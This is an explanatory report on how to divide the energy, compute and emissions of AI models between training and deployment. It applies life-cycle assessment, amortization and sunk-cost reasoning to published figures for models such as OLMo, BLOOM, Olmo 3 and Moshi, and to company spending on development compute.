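# How to divide the energy and compute of AI between training and deployment in reports, comparisons and regulation

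## Training, inference and the method of life-cycle assessment

Building an artificial-intelligence model, called training, uses a large amount of energy before the model provides any service. Using the model, called inference, takes a small amount of additional energy for each request, and there are sometimes billions of requests. Any figure for the energy of a query therefore depends on whether it includes a share of the training energy, and how large a share. Life-cycle assessment, a method developed around manufactured goods, has long-standing procedures for this kind of division.

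OLMo 2 7B, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, makes a good example because its developers published numbers for both expenses. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, report that training took 157 megawatt-hours (MWh). They then sent 2,400 chat prompts to the model at eight per second and measured 0.049 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which is about 0.02 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt. So one honest answer to "how much energy does a query use?" is 0.02 Wh. The other answer needs a guess at how many queries the model will ever serve. With one billion, each query carries 0.157 Wh of training, and the total comes to 0.18 Wh, nearly nine times the first answer. There is no mistake in either. (The billion is only an assumption. The institute did not deploy the model, and the 2,400 prompts were a simulation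 of chat traffic on a single chip.)

Most commercial systems use more energy than this small model. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, gives 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh for an answer from a model that reasons at length first, both excluding training. Even without training, the result depends on what is counted. Google's figure for its median Gemini text prompt is 0.24 Wh, or 0.10 Wh if only the active chips are counted.

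### Training contains inference

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. OLMo 2 7B has about 7 billion parameters. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. OLMo 2 7B went through 4 trillion tokens in pretraining. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions or to reason. Training means all the computation that produces the parameters, including trial runs. The final run is the part of training that produces the released model. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces output one token at a time. Deployment is the period and activity of serving a model to users, and it consists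 mostly of inference.

Training and inference overlap because developers run inference in order to train, mainly in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each task in a batch, and a checker scores them, for example by running the code they contain. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, find that when the update waits for the answers, generating them takes from about half to over 90% of the time of each step. The software that generates the answers also serves users.

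In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured this for Olmo 3, a later model family from the same institute. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, generating answers took 87% of the energy of that version's own post-training, and they call this work "functionally identical" to large-scale deployment. But that post-training used only 98 MWh, while the stages this version shares with its sibling used about 1,515 MWh, so generating answers took roughly 5% of the energy of the final runs behind the model.

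Reinforcement learning can still occupy a lot of hardware. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, lists 20 servers generating answers and 8 updating parameters for the 32-billion-parameter model. The updating servers spent 75% of the time waiting for data. The report puts the ratio of inference to training compute at about 5, but by these figures it would be closer to 10 if the generating servers were always busy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger installation that can use up to 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for updates.

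Developers also use existing models to write training text. Generating this synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this caused slightly more emissions than all the model family's final training runs combined (675 tonnes versus 647).

Generating tokens therefore counts as training if they are used to update a model's parameters and as deployment if they go to a user, even if the server's power readings could be the same in both cases. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for life-cycle assessment of AI models, cites Meta and Google as reporting that inference makes up 70% and 60% of their AI power use, respectively. A company's share could change considerably if it moved the generation of training data from one category to the other.

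### Computation, energy and emissions

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Laws that single out large models use this unit. Training a standard language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, according to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). For OLMo 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, that gives 6 × 7 billion × 4 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

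Energy is the electricity that the meter records. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, a kilowatt-hour is a thousand watt-hours and a megawatt-hour is a million watt-hours. Dividing a job's FLOP by the useful FLOP that the machines deliver per joule gives its energy in joules. For the training of OLMo 2 7B, the rate was around 300 billion useful FLOP per joule, but this figure applies only to that job on those machines.

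Morrison and colleagues simulated chat traffic by sending the same 2,400 prompts to OLMo 2 7B at different speeds, so the number of FLOP hardly changed. The prompts took 0.018 kWh when sent all at once and 0.358 kWh, twenty times as much, when sent at one per second. Most of the gap comes from the running time. The slow test lasted about 27 times as long, and dividing energy by time shows that the chip still drew nearly three quarters as much power. When a chip handles many requests together, it can read the parameters from memory once for all of them, but with one or two requests it does nearly the same reading for far less output.

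Chip-hours are also an unreliable proxy for energy. *TokenJoule* (2026) reports training and inference runs on the same type of chip that took the same time to within 10% but differed in energy per chip by a factor of up to 6.6.

Emissions bring in the power supply. Their unit is the CO2 equivalent (CO2e), the mass of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as the whole mixture of gases released. The usual calculation is

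$$\text{CO}_2\text{e} = \text{energy of the computers} \times \text{PUE} \times \text{carbon intensity}$$

where PUE, power usage effectiveness, is the energy of the whole data centre divided by the energy of its computing equipment, and carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local grid. The 157 MWh for OLMo 2 7B already include the data centre's overhead, and at 0.332 kg per kWh they make 52 tonnes. An earlier model, OLMo 7B, took 149 MWh on a supercomputer that runs on hydropower, and its developers put the emissions at zero. Its twin took less energy, 114 MWh, and caused 70 tonnes. Anyone who ranked the two by emissions would be ranking their power stations. (The zero also leaves out emissions from building the dams and the computer.)

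### The four phases of a life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the method in two standards, ISO 14040 for the framework and ISO 14044 for the detailed requirements. ISO 14040 (ISO, 2006) divides a study into four phases, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2022. A car is a convenient example because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has carried out such a study for the European Union.

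*Goal and scope definition* sets the question, the functional unit and the system boundary. The functional unit is the quantity of useful service to which everything else relates, and the system boundary determines which activities count. ICCT's *Life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions from passenger cars in the European Union* (2025) compares medium-sized cars per kilometre driven. Its system boundary includes vehicle and battery manufacture, maintenance, and the production and consumption of fuel or electricity.

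*Inventory analysis* collects the physical quantities within that boundary, such as materials, litres of fuel and kilowatt-hours.

*Impact assessment* converts these quantities into effects. The effect on the climate is expressed as a mass of CO2e. It is 235 grams per kilometre for a petrol car and 63 grams for a battery-electric car running on the study's projected electricity mix for 2025 to 2044.

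In the *interpretation* phase, the analyst looks for the stages that contribute most to the total and tests how much varying an assumption changes the result.

A car is built once and driven for years, so including its manufacturing emissions in a per-kilometre figure requires an assumed lifetime. *How clean are electric cars in Europe today?* (Negri and Bieker, 2025) uses 240,000 km over 20 years. Each tonne of CO2e from manufacture then adds about 4 grams per kilometre, compared with about 8 grams if the car were driven only 120,000 km. Spreading one-time emissions over units of service is called amortization.

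The same method applies to computer hardware. Emissions from making hardware and buildings, rather than powering them, are called embodied emissions. Morrison and colleagues assume that making a server emits 463 kg of CO2e per chip and that each chip lasts four years. That comes to 0.013 kg per chip per hour, which they add to the emissions of whatever job the chip is running.

Fernandez and colleagues apply the four phases to AI models. The functional unit might be a batch of answered requests, and the inventory covers electricity, water and hardware for every stage from early experiments to daily service. The procedure transfers fairly easily, but researchers have not yet agreed on what it should include. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *From Cradle to Cloud*, reviewed the literature on AI's environmental footprint and found that some studies use "life cycle" to mean only training and inference,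 while others add data collection, infrastructure and embodied emissions.

### The basic formula

Applied to a model, amortization gives

$$\text{footprint per unit} = \frac{\text{training total}}{\text{lifetime volume}} + \text{operating footprint per unit}$$

where the lifetime volume is the number of functional units that the model serves from release to retirement. The footprint can be energy or emissions, as long as both terms use the same one. Fernandez and colleagues write out a fuller version, which puts experiments into the training total and adds embodied emissions in proportion to the time that each job occupies the hardware.

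For OLMo 2 7B, with the requests arriving at eight per second, the formula gives these results:

| Requests over the model's lifetime | Training per request (Wh) | Operation per request (Wh) | Total (Wh) | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.57 | 0.020 | 1.59 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 0.157 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 88% |
| 7.7 billion | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 100 billion | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 7% |

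The total energy per request falls towards the operating figure as use grows, but never below it. Inference has used as much energy as training after about 7.7 billion requests. This break-even point depends on how efficiently the model is served as well as on the training energy. At one request per second, the operating figure rises to 0.15 Wh and break-even comes after only about a billion requests. An operator can therefore report a small training share because its service is inefficient.

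To spread a model's training footprint over its use, an assessor must first decide what counts as training: the final run alone, or also the experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. The assessor must also choose a unit, since dividing by requests, tokens or seconds of chip time spreads the same total differently. The number of units is unknown until the model retires, and may not be known even then. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a 2026 paper from Amazon by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, estimates that the boundary can change the result by a factor of about 5, the unit by 6 to 25 and the length of service by about 2. It concludes that two defensible reports on one model could differ by more than two orders of magnitude. These factors multiply to between 60 and 250, so the conclusion holds towards the upper end of that range, but they don't include uncertainty about the volume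 of use.

When several organisations use one model, they also need a rule for how much of its training each one reports. Thousands of companies may run or adapt an openly released model such as Meta's Llama 3. Bashir and colleagues point out that the same tonnes are counted thousands of times if every company reports the full training emissions, and are not counted at all if none does. Dividing shared emissions among organisations is called allocation. It is a separate step from amortization, which spreads emissions over units of service.

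### A trained model as a capital good

The formula treats a trained model as a capital good, a durable thing like a lorry or a machine tool that takes a large outlay to make and then helps to produce other things for years. The comparison is close enough to justify the arithmetic, because training uses money and energy before the model provides any service, and a fair account of that service includes some of both.

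A lorry eventually wears out, which limits the kilometres over which the energy used to make it can be spread, and analysts can estimate that limit from records of scrapped vehicles. A model's parameters are a file that does not wear out with use, so wear sets no similar limit on the number of answers over which its training energy can be spread.

Copying makes the difference larger. A haulier with too much freight for one lorry needs a second, and manufacturing it causes emissions again. A developer with too many users can copy the model to more servers, which have embodied emissions and draw power, without repeating the training. The number of requests a model can serve over its lifetime therefore has no physical limit, and for a very popular model the training part of the footprint can shrink to almost nothing per request.

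A model usually stays in service until a better one replaces it. Bashir and colleagues list deployment periods of 13 to 25 months for five well-known models, one of which was still in service. Five models are too few for a reliable forecast, and the retirement date depends on what competitors release, which nobody knows at the time of training. Retirement is hard to date at all for openly released models, because copies can keep running on machines the developer doesn't know about.

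## Deciding what the figure is for

A life-cycle assessment must state its goal before any calculation, because the goal determines what to count. For OLMo 2 7B, 0.02 Wh suits someone who wants to know how much energy one more prompt would use, and 0.18 Wh suits someone who wants to assign each prompt a share of the training energy. An analyst who chooses the purpose after calculating can justify either figure.

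Most figures serve one of four purposes:

| Purpose | Question | Treatment of training |
|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory of an organisation | How much did we emit this year? | Full amount in the year it happens |
| Product footprint | How much belongs to one unit of service? | Amortized over the lifetime volume |
| Operating decision, such as one more query or a choice of server | What will change? | Zero for past training |
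| Legal trigger for risky models | How much compute went into this model? | Undivided total |

The legal trigger uses total training compute because lawmakers treat it as a rough sign of what a model can do, and a model doesn't become less capable when more people use it.

### Annual inventories and product footprints

The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol publishes separate accounting standards for organisations and for products. Bashir and colleagues point out in their Amazon paper that the corporate standard covers annual emissions and does not amortize anything. The product standard and ISO 14067, which covers the carbon footprint of products, both count emissions per unit.

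A hypothetical model uses 6,000 MWh for training in year 1. It answers 2 billion queries that year, 6 billion in year 2 and 4 billion in year 3, and is then retired. Each answer takes 0.3 Wh. The training energy, spread over all 12 billion queries, adds 0.5 Wh to each, so the product footprint is 0.8 Wh per query.

| Year | Queries | Annual inventory (MWh) | Product footprint × queries (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
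| 1 | 2 billion | 6,000 + 600 = 6,600 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 4 billion | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Sum | 12 billion | 9,600 | 9,600 |

If the electricity causes 0.4 kg of CO2e per kWh throughout, both columns add up to 3,840 tonnes. But in year 2, when use tripled, the annual inventory fell by 73% while the product method's figure also tripled.

The gap between the annual inventory and the amortized figure closes for a developer that trains an identical model every year. From year 3, it has three models of different ages in service, and the amortized training energy allocated to them totals 6,000 MWh a year, the same amount it uses to train the newest one. If training runs keep getting bigger, the annual inventory remains higher than the amortized figure.

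The sums match only if the developer correctly forecasts the 12 billion queries. If it had forecast 24 billion, it would have assigned 0.25 Wh of training energy to each query, and half of the training energy would still be unassigned when it retired the model.

Customers have annual inventories too. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies that buy AI services, classes those services mainly as purchased goods and services. Customers then need a per-unit figure from the supplier, which under the framework includes amortized training as a separate line. In year 2 of the example, the developer would report no training while its customers reported their shares of 3,000 MWh. Each inventory would follow its own rules, but nobody should add them together.

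The GHG Protocol's *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard* also leaves some doubt about whether a footprint must include training. A company must count the processes that make the product, but it may leave out "non-attributable" processes, such as capital goods and research and development. A developer could treat its final training run as part of making the product, or it could call the model a capital good and omit the training. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* takes a stricter view, based on ISO 14040 and 14044, that capital goods belong in the inventory unless they are negligible. The emissions from training a leading model clearly aren't negligible, so a footprint that omitted them would be hard to defend as a full life-cycle figure, even if it technically conformed to the GHG Protocol standard.

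### Attributional and consequential assessment

An attributional assessment estimates what share of existing impacts belongs to a product. The analyst traces the processes that make and carry the product and assigns it a share of each, using suppliers' own data or averages. A consequential assessment estimates how a decision would change impacts, so the analyst includes a process only to the extent that the decision would make it grow or shrink.

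To calculate an attributional figure for electricity emissions, for example, an analyst would multiply a data centre's consumption by the grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. For a consequential figure, the analyst would identify which power stations would run more, or be built, because of the extra demand.

Attributional figures add up to the total if everybody uses the same rules, but consequential figures usually don't. In the example above, one more query to the finished model adds 0.3 Wh, so 12 billion queries add up to 3,600 MWh. The other 6,000 MWh aren't assigned to any query. The consequential figure is therefore a poor basis for sharing out responsibility, even if it is a good one for making a decision.

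The GHG Protocol requires the attributional approach for product footprints and suggests the consequential one for evaluating reduction projects and public policy. But *Comparison of the GHG protocol with the ISO 14040 series* finds contradictions in the protocol's *Product Standard* that allow it to be read as either attributional or consequential. ISO and the standard's publisher are preparing a joint successor, and the publisher announced its members of the working group in February 2026.

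### The sunk-cost argument

Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024), in *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, make the case against counting past emissions in operating decisions. Their subject is servers, and the emissions in question come from manufacturing them. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, should run a given set of jobs on a given set of servers with the lowest total emissions.
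2. The emissions from making those servers have already happened, and no assignment of jobs can change them.
3. A decision should depend only on what it can still affect. (Economists call this the principle of bygones.)
4. A measure that adds a share of manufacturing emissions to each job can favour an inefficient server because making it caused few emissions.
5. The scheduler should therefore compare operating emissions alone. Manufacturing emissions matter earlier, when someone decides which servers to buy.

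They illustrate the fourth step with two processors, one from 2019 and one from 2023. Per unit of performance per year, the older one accounts for 0.94 grams of CO2, with 0.11 from manufacture and 0.83 from electricity. The newer one accounts for 1.01 grams, with 0.45 from manufacture and 0.56 from electricity. A scheduler that minimises the sum picks the older processor. But the data centre owns both, so their combined manufacturing emissions are 0.56 grams whichever one runs. The total is 1.39 grams if the older processor runs and 1.12 grams if the newer one does. Minimising the sum was meant to reduce emissions, but here it raises them by 24%.

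Bashir and colleagues then simulated the assignment of jobs to 740 servers from an academic data centre at MIT. Including manufacturing emissions raised the total by nearly 30% in the worst case, and by more than 15% at the levels of use in their job records. The simulation placed each job once and never ended it, so these percentages are rough. They also depend on very clean electricity. On the figures for the two processors, a grid with about a quarter more emissions per kilowatt-hour would lead the scheduler to the newer one under either measure. (Counting the manufacture of whole servers, where the study counts only processors, would let the problem persist on dirtier grids.)

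The same logic applies to training, and in one respect more strongly. A server busy with one job can't take another, so heavy use may force the operator to buy more servers. An extra query to a trained model may also add to the need for chips, but it never adds to the training that model needs.

A decision made before training should count the training energy, because none of it has been used yet. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) mentions reasoning models, which can use more energy per answer to reach a performance that would otherwise need additional training in the subject. If the extra training would take 100 MWh and save 1 Wh per answer, it would reduce total energy use only after 100 million answers. A developer who ignored the training energy as "sunk" would miss this threshold.

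### Demand for the next model

The reply to the sunk-cost argument is that the current model's training is over, but over several years its customers' demand still causes more training. Their payments fund the developer's next training run, and investors take the number of customers as evidence that the run is worthwhile.

Computer hardware researchers had a version of this dispute before *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* appeared. A rebuttal on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, defends counting manufacturing emissions in design decisions because doing so reduces demand for carbon-intensive products and gives suppliers a reason to cut their emissions. In *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon*, Bashir, Irwin and Shenoy (2023) accept these benefits but warn that the practice can greatly overstate real reductions. Much of this is compatible with the sunk-cost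 argument, which already allows for manufacturing emissions in purchasing decisions. It is still unresolved whether using an AI model is more like scheduling a job on existing hardware or ordering a new server.

That depends on how strongly future training responds to use, which a formula can make explicit:

$$\text{energy added per query} = \text{operating energy} + \varepsilon \times \frac{\text{future training energy}}{\text{number of queries}}$$

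Here ε is the percentage by which future training grows when use grows by 1%. If a developer will train its next model with investors' money regardless of this year's sales, ε is close to 0 and only the operating energy counts. If it spends a fixed share of revenue on training, and revenue rises in line with use, ε is close to 1. The result then equals the ordinary product footprint if future models need as much training per query as the current one. If they need more, the product footprint is too low.

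No developer starts a training run because of one query, but if some large block of queries does lead a developer to start one, each query has a small chance of completing the block. On average, a query's effect on training is then about the same as if training grew smoothly with the number of queries.

Neither *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* nor the SIGARCH post estimates this response, even for servers. So the reply shows only that ε is probably above zero for sustained demand. That is enough to reject the claim that training never counts, but not to justify assigning the full amortized amount to every decision.

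### A buyer choosing a model

Suppose a company can use either of two finished models that do its work equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy | 300 MWh | 5,000 MWh |
| Lifetime queries | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Training per query | 0.30 Wh | 0.05 Wh |
| Operation per query | 0.20 Wh | 0.35 Wh |
| Product footprint | 0.50 Wh | 0.40 Wh |

B has the smaller product footprint, mostly because it is popular. But A is the better choice for today's batch of queries, since sending them to B uses 0.15 Wh more per query and saves no training. For a contract lasting several years, the buyer should allow for future training. If each developer's ratio of training to use stays the same, A adds 0.20 + 0.30ε Wh per query and B adds 0.35 + 0.05ε, so A is better if ε is below 0.6 and B is better if it is above.

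The product footprint has another problem if the buyer is large, because the buyer's decision changes the average that was meant to guide it. If the buyer brought a billion additional queries to A, the training energy per query would halve to 0.15 Wh and A's footprint would drop to 0.35 Wh, below B's.

A buyer therefore needs separate figures for operation and training, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends. In its example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on how many tokens the model is assumed to serve in its lifetime. If the company halved its use, its reported footprint would halve, but much of the reduction would be in training that had already happened. Whether any of that part of the reduction was real would again depend on ε.

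### A government forecasting electricity demand

A government planning its grid needs to know how much electricity data centres will draw, when and where. Amortized training figures are no use for this. In the first example, the product method gives 1,600 MWh for year 1, but training and running the model draws 6,600 MWh that year. For year 2 it gives 4,800 MWh, of which 3,000 MWh was drawn in year 1.

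Multiplying expected queries by the operating energy per query also fails, because it leaves out the energy for training future models. If the same developer trains a successor in year 3 with 20,000 MWh, it uses 21,200 MWh that year, and the operating figure covers only 1,200 MWh of that. The forecaster has to exclude past training, as the sunk-cost argument recommends, and forecast each year's new training separately. The reply about future demand also applies here, since a policy that changes how much people use AI may change how much developers train.

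The amounts of electricity are large enough for the mistake to matter. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a forecast that data centres' share of US electricity consumption will grow from about 5% in 2025 to between 9% and 17% in 2030. The forecast includes data centres that do work other than AI.

If the government also wants to know the emissions from this growth, the average grid mix may mislead it. Roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to generate its own power on site, and nearly three quarters of that would burn natural gas. The consequential alternative is a long-run marginal rate, the emissions rate of the power stations that operators build because demand has risen permanently. The framework describes this rate as arguably better suited to large, growing loads, but analysts rarely use it and disagree about how to calculate it. The framework therefore lets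 companies choose whether to report it alongside the usual figures.

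## Counting what belongs to training

A product footprint starts from a training total, but developers seldom publish a complete one. The total depends on which activities count, how much of the electricity counts, whether hardware manufacturing counts, and which emissions rate applies where the machines run.

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, shows the effect of each choice. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, the workshop that built it, and they trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, published figures for four boundaries:

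| What counts | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Active chips during the final run | 24.7 |
| The same, plus idle and infrastructure power | 39.3 |
| The same, plus hardware manufacture | 50.5 |
| The whole project | 123.8 |

### From the chips to the whole machine

The final run took 1.08 million chip-hours. Luccioni and colleagues multiplied this by 400 watts, the chip's rated maximum, to get 433 MWh. At the French grid's 57 grams of CO2e per kWh, that is 24.7 tonnes. Most published training figures cover only the chips' energy use in the final run, with or without the data centre's overhead (PUE).

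Idle servers also draw power, as do the network, storage and cooling. On Jean Zay, the team measured 27 kW with the servers off, another 64 kW with the servers on but unused, and another 109 kW during training. PUE overhead excludes the 64 kW because PUE counts idle servers as computing equipment. Over the run's 2,820 hours, the 27 kW and the 64 kW add 257 MWh, or 14.6 tonnes, bringing the total to 39.3 tonnes.

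That total is probably about a fifth too high, because it mixes rated and measured power. The 384 chips would draw 154 kW at their rated maximum, but in the measurements training added only 109 kW to the idle draw. At the measured total of 200 kW, the run would have used 564 MWh and caused about 32 tonnes of emissions.

The 157 MWh figure for OLMo 2 7B is too low because it leaves out the memory, fans and ordinary processors in the servers. In their later study of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues multiplied chip power by 1.74 to include this equipment. The same factor would raise the OLMo 2 7B figure to about 273 MWh. The later study also reports that Olmo 3 caused roughly eight times the emissions of the earlier model family, and attributes this to larger models and a more complex development process. But part of the increase comes from counting more equipment. Applying the factor to both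 families lowers the ratio to about five.

### Manufacturing the hardware

For BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues assumed that making each server emitted 2,500 kg of CO2e and making each of its eight chips emitted another 150 kg. They spread these emissions over six years at 85% use and attributed 11.2 tonnes to the final training run.

The amount of manufacturing assigned to each hour of use depends on the assumed working life. Six years at 85% use is about 45,000 hours. Morrison and colleagues assume four years of constant use, or 35,000 hours. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) assumes four years at 60%, or 21,000 hours. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) spreads the manufacture of the computers over ten years, which is about 78,000 hours at the current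 rate of use. An identical chip could therefore be assigned nearly four times as much manufacturing per hour in one study as in another. The 78,000 hours is probably too high, though, because the ten years include four of lighter work after the chips leave intensive service.

A French consortium trained the open model Lucie 7B on a newer part of Jean Zay. Léobet and colleagues put the footprint of its training at 21.1 tonnes, with 54% from electricity and 46% mostly from manufacture, with small amounts from diesel and leaking refrigerant. For Olmo 3, manufacture accounts for only 4% of the total.

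The electricity supply explains most of this difference. Lucie's training used roughly 520 MWh at 21.7 grams per kWh, or about 11 tonnes. On the Texas grid that supplied Olmo 3, at 332 grams, the same electricity would have caused about 172 tonnes, and the share from hardware manufacture would have dropped to around 5%. Leaving out manufacture is therefore a much larger error, proportionally, on a clean grid than on a dirty one.

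### Where the electricity comes from

*LLaMA* (2023), the report on a model family from Meta, compares BLOOM with OPT, an earlier Meta model of almost the same size. At the emissions rates of the grids actually used, BLOOM's final run caused 27 tonnes of emissions and OPT's caused 82. The report then applies the US average of 385 grams per kWh to every model to remove the effect of location, which gives about 182 tonnes for BLOOM and about 137 for OPT. The order reverses because BLOOM's training used more electricity, but from a much cleaner grid.

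The actual grid rate is the right one for a footprint because it reflects the gases released. The common rate is better for judging how efficient the training was. Bashir and colleagues recommend publishing energy and emissions separately so that readers can make either comparison.

An assessor who doesn't know where training took place can greatly misjudge its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, against published figures of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about the location and electricity mix. Developers' own accounts can contain the same kind of error. Morrison and colleagues give 675 tonnes for generating Olmo 3's synthetic data, exactly what the Texas data centre's overhead and grid rate would produce, but the work ran on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

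The emissions reported for training also depend on whether the developer counts its electricity contracts. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the machines. A market-based figure uses the emissions of the electricity the developer has contracted to buy, including certificates from wind or solar farms. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 MWh on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, and the developer buys wind certificates for all of it. The run's emissions are 400 tonnes under the location-based method and zero under the market-based method. If one developer uses the first method and another uses the second, their figures aren't comparable, even though both methods are accepted.

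### Experiments and failed runs

The total usually depends most on which activities are counted as training. The BigScience project used 3.46 million chip-hours, and powering the active chips emitted 66.3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The final training run accounts for 37% of these emissions, a trial model with 104 billion parameters for 23%, and a model with 1 billion parameters for 14%. Evaluating the models accounts for about 4%. *BLOOM* (2022), the developers' own paper, also gives 37% for the final run.

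The total of 123.8 tonnes for the whole project appears to contain an arithmetic slip. Luccioni and colleagues add 73.3 tonnes for the project's idle power and hardware to the 50.5 tonnes for the final run. This counts the final run's idle power and hardware twice and leaves out the active chips in all the other experiments. Adding the 73.3 tonnes to the 66.3 tonnes from the project's active chips gives 139.6 tonnes. The final run is then 36% of the total, close to its 37% share of the active-chip emissions. Bashir and colleagues combine the 37% with the 123.8 tonnes, although 50.5 is 41% of 123.8.

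Dividing the compute of a whole development project by the compute of its final run gives the development multiplier. An outsider who knows only the final run can use it to estimate the rest, but the published values differ widely:

| Project or company | Measured in | Final runs' share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo family (2025 study) | Energy | 67% | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | Energy of active chips | 37% | 2.7 |
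| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 18% | 5.6 |
| Moshi, text component | Chip-hours | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Moshi, whole project | Chip-hours | under 4% | over 25 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10.4 |

Bashir and colleagues give about 50% for OLMo, but they misread the 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues. The 50% in that study is the ratio of development energy (459 MWh) to the energy of the final runs (913 MWh), so the final runs took two thirds of the total. The 913 MWh include 84 MWh for models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. If those models count as development, the final runs' share falls to 60%.

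Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, is a model for real-time spoken conversation. López-Rauhut and colleagues used the logs of 3,534 training runs to divide the project's compute by purpose. Design and tuning took 71%, while safety analyses and tests of individual design choices together took 11%. Debugging took 3.9%, about as much as the final training. Failed runs used 10%. They made up 42% of all runs (1,472), but the team cancelled most of them quickly.

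They suggest three reasons why Moshi's final run took such a small share of its compute. Few people had built such a model before, so the team had to run many experiments at full scale. The laboratory was also new and had no earlier projects to draw on, and the study counted activities that others often omit. The text component supports the first explanation, because it was a fairly standard language model and its final run took a larger share of its compute, 15.5%.

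The second explanation raises a problem for every other figure in the table. An established laboratory starts a project with methods it developed in earlier projects, and the new project's total doesn't include the compute those projects used. A multiplier can therefore be low because the team worked efficiently or because it had already run the experiments in an earlier project.

In the Olmo 3 project, the multiplier varied between stages. Final runs took 31.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining but less than 9% in every later stage. In the stage where the team tested mixtures of training data, final runs took 2.5%. These figures exclude synthetic data generation. Including it raises the multiplier, measured in operating emissions, from 5.3 to 6.3.

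There is a good case for counting the energy and compute of a failed run toward the model it was meant to produce. Developers can't tell in advance which runs will fail, and they change the next attempt based on what went wrong. A factory that scraps one casting in ten likewise spreads the energy for all ten over the nine it sells.

### What companies spend on development

Large commercial developers don't publish logs like Kyutai's. Denain and Wu (2026) instead used financial documents in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, each over twelve months.

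Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final runs. They divided the FLOP used to train each released model by the useful FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in ordinary training and less in reinforcement learning. To allow for the delay between training and release, they compared each year's spending with the models released one quarter later.

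The final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%. Epoch AI earlier estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion in 2024.

Multipliers based on spending shouldn't be applied directly to FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Development's share would therefore be smaller in FLOP than in dollars. Morrison and colleagues cite this point in the Olmo 3 study but conclude that development would look even larger in FLOP.

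The company figures also include basic research and experiments for models that don't exist yet. When a company's research is growing quickly, dividing this year's spending by this year's final runs attributes some of the work on future models to current ones. The three estimates are good evidence that final runs use a minority of development compute, but poor evidence for the multiplier of any particular model.

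### Abandoned models and shared research

An early dispute concerned an architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a model and keeps the best. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the emissions of one such search in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). Journalists and researchers often repeated the figure as if it were the footprint of training one ordinary model. Patterson and colleagues at Google, where the search was run, found in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the estimate was 88 times too high. The search had tested small models on efficient hardware, while the estimate assumed full-size models on older chips in an average data centre.

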